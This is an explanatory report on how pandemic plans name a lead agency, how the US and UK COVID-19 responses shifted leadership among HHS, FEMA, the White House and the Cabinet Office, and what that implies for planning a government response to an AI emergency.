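# Lead agencies in pandemic plans, who ran the COVID-19 response, and what follows for AI emergency plans

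## What it means to name a lead agency

A lead agency is the body that an emergency plan names to direct or coordinate the whole government's response to one kind of emergency. Before 2020 most governments had named one for a pandemic, usually the health department. The United States again gave the role to its Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) in HHS's *PanCAP adapted U.S. government COVID-19 response plan*, dated 13 March 2020. Five days later President Trump and Vice President Pence told the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates federal help in disasters, that FEMA would lead instead. Lee, Horn and colleagues (2022), in *FEMA's Role in the COVID-19 Federal Pandemic Response*, call this the first known case of FEMA leading the response to a public health incident.

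It is unclear how far the president abandoned the plan when FEMA took over from HHS. HHS went on leading the public health side of the response, and the 13 March plan had already put the vice president above HHS, at the head of the government's effort. Well-informed observers also disagreed about FEMA's new job. Lee and colleagues describe FEMA as the lead federal agency (the US term for a lead agency among federal departments) for the whole-of-government response. The Congressional Research Service said in a separate briefing that FEMA led federal operations on behalf of the White House Coronavirus Task Force. The Council on Foreign Relations called FEMA the main coordinator on the ground, acting on behalf of HHS, the department it had replaced.

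### Four jobs under one word

Part of the trouble is that "lead" covers at least four jobs, and the same body rarely holds all of them.

One power is directing, which means ordering other departments to act. In the United States this power belongs to the president, who can delegate it. The Stafford Act, the law under which presidents declare emergencies and major disasters, allows the president to direct any federal agency to use its powers and resources in support of the states, with or without repayment. An executive order of 1979 and its later amendments delegated that authority to FEMA. In his emergency declaration of 13 March, Trump told FEMA's administrator to "coordinate and direct other Federal agencies" in providing Stafford Act help, but made this subject to HHS's role as lead federal agency. So for a few days FEMA, which held the delegated power to direct other agencies, was formally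 subordinate to HHS.

Coordinating is a weaker role than directing, and much more common. A coordinator collects reports, writes a shared plan, finds out which department has the people or equipment, and follows up on gaps, but cannot compel anyone to act. Most of a lead department's duties in British plans are coordination. *The Amber Book* (2025), the UK government's crisis handbook, distinguishes the two roles at the top of its scale of responses, where the last step is from a response that the centre coordinates to one that it directs.

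A body can also lead by supplying expertise, a role HHS kept after 19 March 2020. West Nile virus is an earlier and clearer example. Lee and colleagues note that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the public health agency within HHS, served as lead federal agency even though the president had declared Stafford Act emergencies in New York and New Jersey. A Stafford Act declaration therefore does not automatically make FEMA the lead, because someone has to decide that coordination or supply has become a bigger problem than medical knowledge.

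The last job is answering to the public, which means explaining decisions while people are still arguing over them and accounting for them afterwards. Under the Amber Book, a lead department informs the public and the media, briefs ministers, accounts to Parliament and leads in submitting evidence to any later inquiry. In an emergency of limited scale, the Government Communication Service puts the lead department's director of communications in command of the communications response. The need to answer to the public can shift the lead to a higher level of government even when a department is coping. The UK government counts outside scrutiny, along with impact, complexity and context, among the reasons for moving a crisis to a higher tier, because people come to expect national leadership as an event grows.

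If a plan states only that a given department "leads", readers have to guess which of these jobs the department has, and they will probably guess differently. Assigning each job separately is safer, even where one body gets three of them.

### The American building blocks

In American emergency planning, local and state governments act first, and the federal government supports them when an incident exceeds what they can handle, generally after a governor has asked. FEMA says a response should be "locally executed, state, tribe, and territory-managed, and federally supported." Under the Stafford Act, a governor or tribal chief executive requests a major disaster declaration on the ground that the event is beyond local capacity. The president can declare an emergency without a request if it is primarily a federal responsibility, and earlier presidents had used this exception for incidents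 involving federal property. On 13 March 2020, Trump became the first president to use it for the entire country at once.

The National Response Framework describes how the federal side fits together. It is a guide from the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, and it sorts federal help into "emergency support functions", each with a coordinating agency and several supporting ones. Number 8 is public health and medical services, and its coordinator is HHS. As a rule one lead federal agency stands over the federal effort as a whole. (How people then work together on the ground is the business of the incident command system, a standard way of organising a response.)

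The clearest legal basis for HHS to lead in a pandemic is the Public Health Service Act, under which the health secretary "shall lead all Federal public health and medical response" to public health emergencies. That does not obviously include school closures, freight flights for masks or payments to people out of work. The pandemic plans were based on a wider role for HHS. HHS's *COVID-19 (2019-nCoV)* (2020), a set of internal slides from 12 February, lists the assumptions of FEMA's 2018 pandemic plan, including that HHS would become lead federal agency for the whole of government. The 13 March plan also cited a presidential directive on choosing lead agencies, but that directive is secret, and even Congress's own researchers had not reviewed it when they wrote their account. The documents that were public in early 2020 therefore gave a firm legal basis for HHS to lead the public health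 and medical response, but a much less clear one for it to lead the rest of the government's response.

The Stafford Act provides access to FEMA's disaster money, which the health statute's leadership clause does not. FEMA reported spending about $90 billion from its Disaster Relief Fund on the pandemic by the end of 2021. Once a president has declared a disaster under the Act, FEMA is bound to be near the centre of the response because it runs the fund, whichever agency the pandemic plan names as lead.

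### The British building blocks

In the United Kingdom, the lead government department is the one responsible for planning for, responding to and recovering from a given risk. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates other departments, chooses the lead, usually the department that already handles the policy area. The UK government document *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (2023) assigns infectious human disease in England to the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) at every stage, from assessing the risk to recovery, while Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland lead for themselves. DHSC also held the role in 2020.

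Other entries on that list divide the lead among departments. In England, the environment department leads the response to floods and the department for local government leads the recovery. Severe storms have no single lead for the response. Most entries assign the lead by the cause of the emergency, but the storm entry assigns it by consequence, with health effects going to DHSC, aviation to the transport department and telecommunications to the technology department. The Cabinet Office coordinates from the outset if officials expect the effects to cut across sectors.

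COBR, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, is the central crisis meeting of ministers and officials, and sits above the departments. Thomas (2023), a former senior civil servant now at the Institute for Government, a think tank, describes COBR before the pandemic in *Expert Report for the UK Covid-19 Public Inquiry*. Thomas stresses that it existed primarily to share information and guide coordination, and only secondarily to make decisions. The prime minister may chair it or have another minister or an official do so. Ministers get scientific evidence partly through SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, which the government formally set up in 2009. SAGE assesses the science and gives its view, but has no command over anyone.

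Which of these bodies leads depends on how severe the emergency is. The UK government (2010) used three levels for emergencies that need central involvement. At level 1, "significant", support comes mainly from a lead department or a devolved administration. Level 2, "serious", covers events with a prolonged impact that need sustained central coordination, and typically involves COBR. Level 3 is "catastrophic". These levels were in force when COVID-19 arrived.

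The 2025 handbook instead has three tiers, which don't correspond to the earlier scale because they start lower, with a purely local response. The lead department runs the response in the second tier, and the third tier is COBR. One threshold for the third tier is that the emergency "surpasses the capacity or levers" of the lead department. This is a sensible test, but applying it requires someone to know beforehand what those levers are. The Cabinet Office now takes on a leadership role itself in a whole-system emergency, which affects so many parts of government and society that no single department covers it.

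### Why plans name a lead in advance

The obvious reason to name a lead agency in advance is speed. Under the Amber Book, when it is unclear who should lead, the Cabinet Office has to advise the prime minister's office on a choice and hold the response together until a lead is confirmed. The handbook's example is a fuel shortage that turns into public disorder. This arrangement can work, but it takes up the first hours of a crisis with a question that officials could have settled years earlier.

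A named lead also gives everyone else one place to call. Under British rules, the lead department is the main point of contact between central government and the groups running the response locally. This matters most to people outside the capital, who cannot be expected to keep track of which committees have been replaced.

The most important reason to name a lead agency, though, is that a risk needs an owner before any emergency, someone whose job is to assess it, write the plan, run the exercises and take the blame if none of this happens. In *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), the Cabinet Office justifies the lead department model by saying it provides "a clear line of accountability". Each risk in the national assessment has an owner who must estimate its likelihood and impact, and the Department of Health and Social Care describes itself as both lead department and owner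 of the pandemic risks. On 26 November 2026 the government added the Cabinet Office's *Lead Government Department Expectations Set* (2026), which describes in 79 pages what lead departments should do at each stage. Departments can use it to assess themselves.

COVID-19 complicates this argument. The United Kingdom had a named owner for pandemics, yet its government has since conceded that it "was not as prepared as it should have been", so naming an owner evidently does not guarantee preparation. It can also lead other bodies to prepare less. FEMA had not expected to lead, and its review of its own performance, which Lee and colleagues quote, found that its regional pandemic plans either did not exist or did not account for what particular places could and could not do. Thomas argues that in an all-consuming crisis the work of the other departments matters almost as much as the lead's, so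 a plan that names a lead should also give the other departments something to prepare.

### If the head of government can always overrule the plan

A standing objection to naming a lead agency is that a president or prime minister can set it aside at any moment, and in a large enough emergency probably will. Under the American framework, the president leads the federal response whatever the type of incident. In Britain, individual ministers hold much of the formal legal power, but Thomas regards the prime minister as "very clearly the ultimate decision maker" in practice. Both countries transferred the lead role in 2020. Markson (2025) reports in *Crisis response handbook update sets out more prominent role for Cabinet Office* that the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic went so far as to call for abolishing the lead department model for whole-system emergencies. The government declined,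 and kept departments as owners of the risk while giving the Cabinet Office a larger role.

The objection seems right about who will take the biggest decisions, but it is weaker as an argument against naming a lead agency. Thomas answers that even when a prime minister leads from the first day, some department still has to be assigned to give the main advice, and that this matters administratively. A head of government who steps in also needs a plan, trained staff, a list of suppliers and people who have already met each other. Whether these exist depends on whoever owned the risk beforehand. The objection does rule out a plan that makes no allowance for the head of government taking over. The American plan of 13 March was better than that, since it allowed HHS to ask FEMA for help with overall coordination while HHS kept the medical lead.

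Choosing a name is therefore only the start. Someone writing a plan, or judging one, has a series of further decisions to work through, roughly in this order:

1. Can the proposed lead do the job? This calls for a capacity check, which compares what the plan asks with the body's legal powers, money, staff, supply operations and access to the head of government.
2. If the emergency outgrows the lead, who takes over, and what sets off the hand-over?
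3. Which decisions belong to the national government, and which to states or regions?
4. At what point should the head of government take charge in person?
5. Should the lead and its escalation be in law, or at least written down as fixed levels, as they were in Taiwan and South Korea?
6. Should the government create new bodies in the middle of an emergency, or expand the ones it has?
7. How should command work if the emergency lasts for years?
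8. Where do scientific experts stand in relation to the elected leaders who decide?
9. Who revises these roles afterwards, and on what evidence?

Planners face the same decisions for an AI emergency, meaning a sudden leap in AI capability, or an event caused by AI, that needs urgent action by several parts of government. In a pandemic, the health department is the obvious candidate to lead, but for an AI emergency planners must first find out whether there is an obvious candidate.

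## Checking whether the named lead can do the job: the US health department

Anyone with the plan, the statutes and a budget table can run a capacity check at a desk. The first step is to list what the plan expects the lead to do. The second is to write beside each item what the body could do tomorrow, without a new law, a new appropriation or another department's consent. Most of the answers fall under five headings:

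- **Legal powers:** can the lead order other departments to act, or only ask them?
- **Money:** how much could it spend in the first week, and how long would more take to arrive?
- **Staff:** how many trained people could it send out at once, and have they worked together before?
- **Supply operations:** what does it hold, how does that compare with the estimated need, and how does a request become a delivery?
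- **Access to the head of government:** whose report reaches the president or prime minister?

HHS at the end of 2019 is a good test case because it had just spent much of a year rehearsing its role as lead agency and recording what went wrong.

### What the plans expected of HHS

Section 2801 of the Public Health Service Act gives the health secretary the medical lead. The Act also lets the secretary take operational control of other departments' emergency medical assets if those departments agree, but never of the military's. Within HHS, the work fell mainly to the Office of the Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response (ASPR, which can also mean the assistant secretary).

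The Biological Incident Annex of January 2017 and the Pandemic Crisis Action Plan of January 2018 went further than the statute. Both made HHS the lead federal agency for a nationwide influenza pandemic, with FEMA coordinating support for the broader response. They also made HHS the "originator" of support tasks between federal agencies whenever a response needed federal medical help, meaning HHS was supposed to assign work to other departments. FEMA wrote the 2018 plan. According to the agency's later account in Lee and colleagues, FEMA was not expected under that plan to lead the whole response or to manage medical supplies for the states nationally. On paper, those two jobs were therefore either HHS's responsibility or unassigned.

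### The rehearsal: Crimson Contagion

HHS designed the Crimson Contagion exercises because its experience with the 2009 influenza pandemic, Ebola and Zika suggested that the country was poorly prepared for emergencies FEMA does not lead. The main exercise ran from 13 to 16 August 2019, after two discussion exercises and a federal seminar. According to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), it involved 12 states, 15 tribal governments, 74 local health departments or regional coalitions, 87 hospitals, more than 100 private organisations, 19 federal bodies and the White House National Security Council.

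In the scenario, tourists carry a new influenza virus out of China, and doctors first detect it in the United States in Chicago. The exercise began 47 days after the first US case, with forecasts of 110 million illnesses, 7.7 million hospital admissions and 586,000 deaths. More than 35 operations centres took part, and evaluators compared the players' actions with what the plans prescribed.

The most important finding was that the 2017 and 2018 plans "do not outline the organizational structure of the federal government response" when HHS leads. Some officials came to the exercise thinking HHS was the only lead, while others thought it led on health and medicine and FEMA led on everything else. Participants adopted the second reading, and supporting departments then did not know whom to report to. FEMA asked HHS for guidance on matters outside medicine and often got no answer before the exercise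 ended. Several states wanted to organise themselves to match the federal government, but nobody had told them how it was organised. On the first day of the exercise, FEMA and HHS managers had to sketch out how they would work together. A reader could have found this gap in the plans by looking for an organisation chart with HHS at the top.

HHS both ran and evaluated this exercise, and several of its conclusions amount to requests for more money and power for HHS, so it is fair to give them somewhat less weight. Some of the confusion also came from the exercise itself. HHS notes that by day 47 of a real pandemic, officials would probably have worked out who should be on which conference call.

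But the Defense Department, which had no obvious interest in enlarging HHS, had reached two of the same conclusions in May 2017, in a discussion exercise called Hidden Peril V. It found that HHS and FEMA needed to "de-conflict their leadership roles" and that HHS needed a faster route to emergency money, according to the follow-up notes to *Defense Civil Support* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. FEMA revised the pandemic plan and sent GAO evidence that it had dealt with the findings, and GAO closed its recommendation. In August 2019, 19 months after the revised plan came out, officials from across the government still could not agree on who was in charge.

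### What HHS had at the end of 2019

**Legal powers.** In a declared disaster, FEMA can give another department a "mission assignment", a task paid for by the Disaster Relief Fund. HHS had no equivalent. Presidential Policy Directive 44, the secret directive on lead agencies, allowed a department like HHS to lead but, by HHS's account, gave it no way to assign or fund work in other departments. The Economy Act of 1932 let HHS pay other departments for help, but only for things HHS had the authority to do or buy itself, which is a serious limit when the lead's problems include closed schools and broken supply chains. Declaring a public health emergency added little. HHS gave two examples of what it unlocked in other departments: military trauma teams, which are irrelevant to influenza, and job grants from the Department of Labor. A 2003 presidential directive also still put the secretary of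 homeland security in charge of coordinating federal operations. A government lawyer could have found these problems by reading the four documents side by side.

HHS estimated that it would need more than $10 billion as soon as scientists identified a severe new strain. The obvious source was the Public Health Emergency Fund, but Congress had put no new money into it since 1999 and it had been virtually empty since 2012, according to *Historically Unprepared*, a report by the majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. CDC's separate reserve for infectious disease was also low. HHS would therefore need a special request to Congress, which it said could take more than two months to produce usable funds. In 2020 the administration made its request on 24 February, 34 days after the first confirmed American case. The White House budget office wrote at the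 time that no agency had lacked resources, but numerous federal officials told the committee's staff that a shortage of money had significantly constrained them.

Money also affected whether anyone would follow the lead agency's advice. In the exercise, CDC recommended that schools delay opening for six weeks. Chicago's health department estimated that closures would cost the city roughly $40 million a week, and states became less willing to act on the advice until they knew that Stafford Act funding was coming. Nobody could tell them, because officials disagreed about whether the Act covered pandemics. HHS thought a nationwide emergency declaration was unlikely, but President Trump issued one seven months later. Someone checking capacity in 2019 would therefore have been right that this funding was uncertain, but probably wrong about whether the president would declare a nationwide emergency.

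**Staff.** ASPR sent a team to FEMA's national coordination centre during the exercise. Other agencies praised the team's work, but it had too few people to cover all the simultaneous meetings. States sent most of their questions to ASPR's regional coordinators, most of whom worried about how heavily the system relied on them. These problems should not have been a surprise, because ASPR had already struggled to staff a much smaller response. GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) cites an earlier finding that ASPR was slow to deploy staff to Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands after the 2017 hurricanes, and did not put enough people in the emergency operations centres.

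**Supply operations.** Years before COVID-19, CDC estimated that health workers would need between 1.7 and 3.5 billion N95 respirators (close-fitting masks that filter out particles) in a pandemic. In January 2020 the national stockpile held 12.5 million, less than 1% of the low estimate, and many of them had expired. For lack of funds, HHS had never replaced the protective equipment it handed out in the 2009 pandemic. Foreign factories made at least 80% of surgical masks, gowns and gloves. WITF's *FEMA predicted pandemic effects last summer, said nation's preparedness would be tested* (2020) describes a July 2019 assessment in which FEMA predicted that a pandemic would cause shortages of medical supplies and overwhelm hospitals.

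The system for distributing supplies was as weak as the stock itself. CDC controlled the stockpiled influenza vaccine, one ASPR division controlled the national stockpile, and another ASPR branch controlled everything else, and each tracked its supplies separately. HHS had no standard request form, so states wrote their requests as essays and sent them again when nobody acknowledged them. Distribution went no better in the actual pandemic. In March 2020 the government was dividing supplies by population, so New Jersey received less than 5% of the N95 respirators it asked for, while North Dakota received more than 73,000 even though it had asked for no protective equipment.

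**Access to the head of government.** Senior officials had agreed before the exercise that HHS would write a single briefing on the pandemic for the National Security Council. HHS sent one on the first day. On the second day FEMA sent its own, in its usual format and to its usual list. Some of the information differed, and the recipients did not know which briefing to use. This failure was harder to spot in advance because the agreement was sound and HHS kept to it. Someone would have had to read FEMA's standing procedures and ask who would suspend them.

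### The first live test: bringing Americans home

Between 28 January and 17 February 2020, the State Department flew home 808 people from Wuhan and the surrounding province, and 329 from the *Diamond Princess*, a cruise ship that Japan had quarantined at Yokohama. HHS housed them for 14 days at five military sites, and the last quarantine ended on 2 March. The operation was tiny compared with what came later, but HHS's arrangements for deciding who was in charge still failed.

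Three agencies inside HHS had a claim to lead. The Administration for Children and Families (ACF), which mostly provides social services, runs the programme that helps Americans returning from crises abroad, and it had written the national plan for emergency repatriation. ASPR handled medical emergencies, and CDC had the power to quarantine. ACF started following its plan but stopped because HHS's lawyers had decided that the flights were an "evacuation and quarantine" and so fell under CDC's authority. CDC told GAO that nobody had informed it of this decision. None of the three agencies could explain to GAO how an evacuation differs from a repatriation, or which plan applies to an evacuation.

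ACF, CDC and the State Department all told GAO that ASPR had led the repatriation effort. ASPR's officials said they had been supporting ACF and CDC. Government Executive's *Faulty Planning and Coordination Hampered the Government's Early Pandemic Repatriation Efforts* (2021) notes that all three HHS agencies described their own role as support.

The consequences were immediate at March Air Reserve Base in California, where the first flight landed on 29 January. ACF had spent several days preparing with state officials to receive the passengers near a different airport. HHS moved the operation to the base the day before the landing, and most of the state's staff did not follow. ASPR took control the day the flight arrived, but its management team did not reach the base until 31 January, and its staff there believed they were in a supporting role. CDC had asked passengers to stay voluntarily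 for 72 hours. One tried to leave, and Riverside County had to issue its own order to hold that person before CDC imposed a federal quarantine on the 31st. Staff doing the same tasks wore different protective equipment, and an ACF official told colleagues to take theirs off at a meeting with passengers to avoid "bad optics".

A second dispute arose in Japan, over passengers who tested positive while on their way to the planes. ASPR's leaders let them board alongside people who had not tested positive, against CDC's guidance and a warning from ASPR's own field staff. CDC officials said they had not approved this, but State Department officials recalled that CDC's leadership had.

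It is unclear how much harm all this did. GAO documented avoidable risk but did not trace any infection to the confusion. CDC counted three COVID-19 cases among the Wuhan passengers and 43 among the ship's passengers, many of whom could have caught it on board. ACF noted that nobody on the first Wuhan flight tested positive.

Most of the causes could have been found in existing documents. ASPR based its claim to operational control on a March 2018 memorandum with ACF, but ACF said the two had never finalised it, and neither gave GAO a copy. ASPR's repatriation plans were still drafts. The national plan suggested that CDC should run quarantines, but only in a section on Ebola, which CDC said applied to no other disease. GAO also reviewed HHS's pandemic exercises from 2005 to 2019 and found that none, including the large Crimson Contagion exercise, covered repatriation.

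The dispute continued after the emergency. In January 2026, GAO reported that HHS had only partly carried out GAO's two recommendations, which were to settle the roles and to rehearse them. ACF now says that ASPR has no role in emergency repatriations but has not shown that ASPR agrees.

### How much of this was HHS's fault

HHS has a good defence on powers and money. The statute gave it the health and medical response, and the plans then extended that role to leading the whole government without giving it the authority to do so. FEMA's administrator, Peter Gaynor, pointed to the same division of labour when he was asked on television on 22 March 2020, days after FEMA had taken over, whether the agency had really had no warning. He said the public health and medical mission belonged by statute to HHS, E&E News reported.

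The budget was also suited to much smaller events. The Senate committee's staff, who otherwise criticise the Trump administration harshly, trace the underfunding back more than two decades and across several administrations. Annual funding for the programme that prepares hospitals for emergencies had fallen by nearly half since 2003. HHS's after-action report recommended a $10 billion contingency fund and clear authority to lead. HHS could not give itself the money or the power to command other departments, and the report's covering message is dated 9 December 2019, far too late for Congress to act before the pandemic.

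This defence does not apply to the repatriation. All three agencies in dispute answered to the health secretary, who could have named one of them as lead in a memo, without new legislation. HHS also did not need Congress in order to adopt a standard request form or have two ASPR offices track supplies in the same system.

FEMA would also have failed a capacity check, so it doesn't follow that the planners should have named it instead. It had no planned role in national medical supply, and only 3% of its 2017 national exercises were devoted to infectious disease and biological incidents. When a proposed lead fails, planners can give it the missing powers and money, reduce the role to what it can do, or arrange for another body to supply what it lacks. HHS recommended some of each. Besides the fund and the new authority, HHS wanted to rewrite the pandemic plans with FEMA so that, when HHS led,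 the agencies would work under a joint command and use FEMA's national and regional organisation.

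## Planning for the lead to change hands: Washington, January 2020 to January 2021

By the time HHS got a joint command with FEMA on 20 March 2020, the overall lead had moved three times in less than eight weeks. Until late January, the National Security Council, where the president's security advisers and the main departments meet, had coordinated the response through daily meetings at assistant-secretary level. The table shows what followed, using Lee and colleagues' chronology plus a row for the return of functions to HHS in mid-2020.

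| Date | Who led | Legal basis | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2020 | Health secretary Alex Azar, as chair of the new White House Coronavirus Task Force | The National Biodefense Strategy and the presidential memorandum behind it | Coordination rises from assistant secretaries to senior officials of several departments |
| 31 January | Azar, for public health and medicine | Public Health Service Act | HHS gains its emergency powers, but none over other departments |
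| 26 February | Vice President Pence, for the whole government | The president's general leadership of any federal response | Coordination and public messaging move to the vice president's office |
| 13 March | HHS overall, with FEMA running disaster aid | Stafford Act, alongside the health statute | FEMA's disaster money becomes available |
| 18 to 20 March | FEMA as lead federal agency, with HHS keeping public health | Stafford Act | Eight HHS task forces move to FEMA's headquarters |
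| 20 March | A Unified Coordination Group of FEMA and HHS officials | National Response Framework and the pandemic plans | A small group takes the operational decisions |
| May and June | HHS for most of the task forces' work, the Defense Department for some purchasing | None in Lee and colleagues' chronology | FEMA frees staff for the hurricane season but stays in the response |
| 20 January 2021 | A White House COVID-19 Response Team under Jeffrey Zients | Executive order | President Biden has one coordinator inside the White House |

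The rows overlap because most changes added a new leader above the old one without removing the old one. Azar, for example, remained chair of the task force after Pence took charge.

### Changes that officials learned about from the news

The response needed a coordinator more senior than an assistant secretary, as Matthew Pottinger, then deputy national security adviser, told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. But chairing the task force gave Azar no power over other departments. Azar later told the committee that a White House official had always run the task force, because "no Cabinet secretary can command the efforts of peer Cabinet colleagues". If that is right, for four weeks the announced leader of the response could not direct it. The first list of members also omitted Robert Kadlec, the assistant secretary (ASPR) whose job was to manage the federal medical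 response, an omission Azar called inadvertent.

Accounts differ on why Trump then put Pence in charge. Joe Grogan, who ran domestic policy in the White House, said officials had recognised that the virus would affect all of American life. Olivia Troye, an adviser to Pence, said the White House was worried about mixed messages and wanted full control of what was said. Kadlec said Trump had lost confidence in Azar because of CDC's failures to test for the virus and contain it. These reasons could all be true, but they imply different jobs for the new leader, and nobody wrote down which job Pence was given.

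Few people had any warning. Azar heard about it from the White House chief of staff on the evening of the announcement. Daniel Jernigan, then second in command of CDC's response, learned of it from a media report. Pence's adviser had about three hours to draft remarks for him.

The change had some benefits. Larry Kerr, an HHS official, thought that relations with the states improved under Pence, a former governor. FEMA's administrator, Peter Gaynor, valued direct access to the person making decisions. But inside HHS, emailed instructions replaced the daily calls, and Kerr said staff received tasks without enough context to carry them out.

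On 2 March HHS put Kadlec in charge of the department's response, and he learned of it from a Politico article. Sometime in March, Pence's chief of staff asked Troye to keep Kadlec out of task force meetings. Troye gave the committee no particular reason for the request, but remembered Kadlec warning that the national stockpile would run out. Kadlec therefore lost the chance to report on HHS's response to the people directing the whole government's response.

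FEMA was not part of the task force either, as it told Congress in early March, and it turned down an invitation to testify on the ground that it had little to say. On 4 March, nine days before the Stafford Act declaration, it reported that it was not preparing for one. FEMA had been sending staff to HHS since 10 February, and more than 50 were there by mid-March. They could see HHS falling behind, but FEMA's administrator had no seat on the task force, which would soon tell the agency to take over.

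### Six days with two leads

David Bibo, a senior FEMA official, told the Senate committee that 13 to 18 March was "a stormy period where we needed clarity quickly". The president had activated FEMA's statute while HHS's was still in force, and it was unclear which agency would be "first among equals".

According to FEMA's *Pandemic Response to Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (2021), a review of the agency's own work, the secret directive on lead agencies covers the choice of a lead before a Stafford Act declaration but does not stipulate what happens to that lead afterwards. The declaration of 13 March kept HHS as lead, a situation the directive did not cover.

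Gaynor went to the White House three times on 18 March. The first visit was to brief Pence and others on what FEMA could do. At the second, Trump told Gaynor to take over. At the third, about logistics, Gaynor asked whether FEMA would be working in support of HHS, and the answer was no. Leaders from both agencies then stood at a whiteboard and moved teams from one to the other. Josh Dozor, who had led FEMA's staff at HHS, called it "a surreal experience reorganizing the government in two hours". By that evening HHS staff were working in FEMA's National Response Coordination Center, the operations room at its headquarters. Trump and Pence told the governors about the change by video the next day.

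The change was fast, and senior officials told FEMA's reviewers that the lines of authority were clear. But further down, managers in the operations room and members of the task forces said nobody had properly told them about the change, and some were still working from the 13 March announcement, under which HHS led. The review drew on 244 interviews and on surveys with more than 7,000 responses. Its main findings are mostly favourable to FEMA, which makes admissions like this one easier to believe. Even the page introducing the review calls FEMA the "lead for federal operations coordination", a narrower title than lead federal agency.

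The Unified Coordination Group began work on 20 March. FEMA normally sets up a joint command with a state, and had never before used such a group to bring federal agencies together at national level. Currie (2020), in *FEMA's Role in the Response and Related Challenges*, testimony to Congress from a director at GAO, lists FEMA's administrator, Kadlec and a representative of CDC as members. FEMA's review adds the assistant secretary for health. The group met daily until 2 June, mainly to decide who should get scarce medical supplies. It had no written procedures, so staff often did not know which decisions needed its approval.

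### Overlapping teams, missing powers

The eight task forces arrived at FEMA as complete units. They covered testing, laboratories, data, supply chains, hospitals, medical treatments, limits on daily life and continuity of government. Most of their leaders had been experts from HHS and the Defense Department, few of whom had worked under the incident command system. The operations room already had sections for planning, tracking events and finding resources, so two teams dealt with supplies and several dealt with data. Two to three weeks passed before anyone defined how the task forces fitted in.

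Most task forces had one leader from HHS and one from FEMA. Staff could not tell whether the two were equals, and some received conflicting orders. The supply and data teams often took instructions from the White House task force, either instead of or in addition to those from the operations room's chief. Senior leaders told FEMA's reviewers that they thought the operations room had been included in these exchanges.

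Plans written before 2020 did not provide for the White House task force or the supply group that formed around Jared Kushner, the president's son-in-law and adviser. Kushner attended Gaynor's briefing on 18 March. FEMA's review does not cover the actions of other bodies, so it is hard to judge from it how much his group helped or got in the way. Riecker, an emergency manager, calls the review incomplete in the blog post *FEMA's First Lessons Learned From COVID-19* because it excludes outside influences on the response. The criticism is fair, since the review can establish that orders came from outside FEMA's chain of command but not whether they were good.

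FEMA also received the job before all the powers that went with it. On 1 April, its administrator got new pandemic powers under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its orders for scarce goods ahead of other customers'. The agreement with ASPR that let FEMA obtain and distribute supplies from the national stockpile is dated 5 April, 17 days after the takeover.

It was unclear who could change how the stockpile allocated supplies. On 20 March Azar sent Kadlec a text that began "I'm out of this" but said New York City needed a surge of protective equipment. He added in a second message that "anything I say is not an order". Azar later told the Senate committee that FEMA was by then responsible for allocation. The stockpile still divided equipment by population until 19 April, when it sent out the last of what it held for the states. HHS officials also worried about how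 FEMA was allocating other medical supplies. Kevin Yeskey, Kadlec's deputy, said FEMA at first decided alone where to send them, without the necessary expertise. A panel of FEMA, ASPR and Defense Department officials fixed this, and Yeskey said things then moved quickly.

States noticed the change mostly when they requested help. After 13 March, states would tell FEMA that they had already asked HHS or ASPR, and FEMA had to reconcile the two sets of requests. FEMA, HHS and the Defense Logistics Agency kept supply records in separate systems that did not exchange data. Of 1,432 state staff who answered a survey, only 35% had used FEMA's request system. Many states emailed their requests instead, and FEMA's regional staff had to reformat them and enter them by hand. Some states that thought FEMA was neglecting them went straight to the White House.

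FEMA had some clear successes. In the second half of March, states and other governments asked for 133,239 ventilators, but the stockpile had begun the month with 16,600 ready to send. On 1 April FEMA started requiring evidence of current stocks and hospital occupancy with each request. By mid-April the feared shortage had clearly not arrived. FEMA also paid for 249 flights to bring in medical supplies, which arrived in about five days instead of the 30 to 45 they took by ship. Currie notes that distributors sent half of these goods to areas of need and sold the rest through their normal networks.

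The evidence on FEMA's allocation decisions in general conflicts. According to FEMA's own review, new analytical tools let the agency base these decisions on data. DHS OIG's *Lessons Learned from FEMA's Initial Response to COVID-19* (2021), an audit by the inspector general of FEMA's parent department, found that FEMA had neither reliable data for them nor a process for allocating scarce protective equipment. When the Senate committee asked FEMA how it had calculated who got what, FEMA could not give specifics. These two outside bodies reached much the same conclusion, which is safer to rely on than FEMA's account of itself.

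### Giving the work back

To prepare for hurricanes, FEMA began returning work to HHS in May and June. On 15 June the remaining task forces became working groups under HHS. Some purchasing had been moving to the Defense Department since May, and vaccine development had its own programme, Operation Warp Speed.

This hand-over was calmer than the one in March but not much clearer. GAO found that nobody had properly defined which supply duties were moving to HHS. In September 2020 it recommended that HHS settle this in consultation with FEMA, and a year later the recommendation was still open. FEMA also stayed heavily involved, keeping its operations room at its highest activation level for 426 days, until May 2021.

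By then Biden had issued a published executive order creating a White House team with one coordinator, an improvement on a press conference and a series of private meetings. He kept FEMA involved, and it set up mass vaccination sites. He also raised the federal share of eligible emergency costs from 75% to 100%.

### Did the takeover break the plan or repair it?

Kyle McGowan, then chief of staff at CDC, thought constantly changing leaders was one of the response's biggest failings: "You would never fight a war that way." The Senate committee's majority staff agreed that the changes contributed to poor coordination, avoidable delay and a lack of accountability. Many of the senior officials they interviewed could not explain why the lead agency had changed. On this view, the White House discarded a brand-new plan and gave the lead to an agency that had not prepared for it.

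Defenders of the takeover answer that HHS was already failing and that only FEMA was big enough to help. ASPR had about 800 people, while FEMA had about 20,000. An ASPR regional office had four to six staff, while a FEMA regional office had 150 to 200. Gaynor told the committee that the response "would have failed" under the original HHS-led structure.

The 13 March plan partly supports the defenders. Under it, widespread domestic transmission or a Stafford Act declaration might require a Unified Coordination Group in FEMA's operations room. Both conditions existed by 19 March, so the plan had largely provided for the joint command. But it left HHS to ask for FEMA's help, and did not describe the White House ordering FEMA to take over or what HHS should do if that happened.

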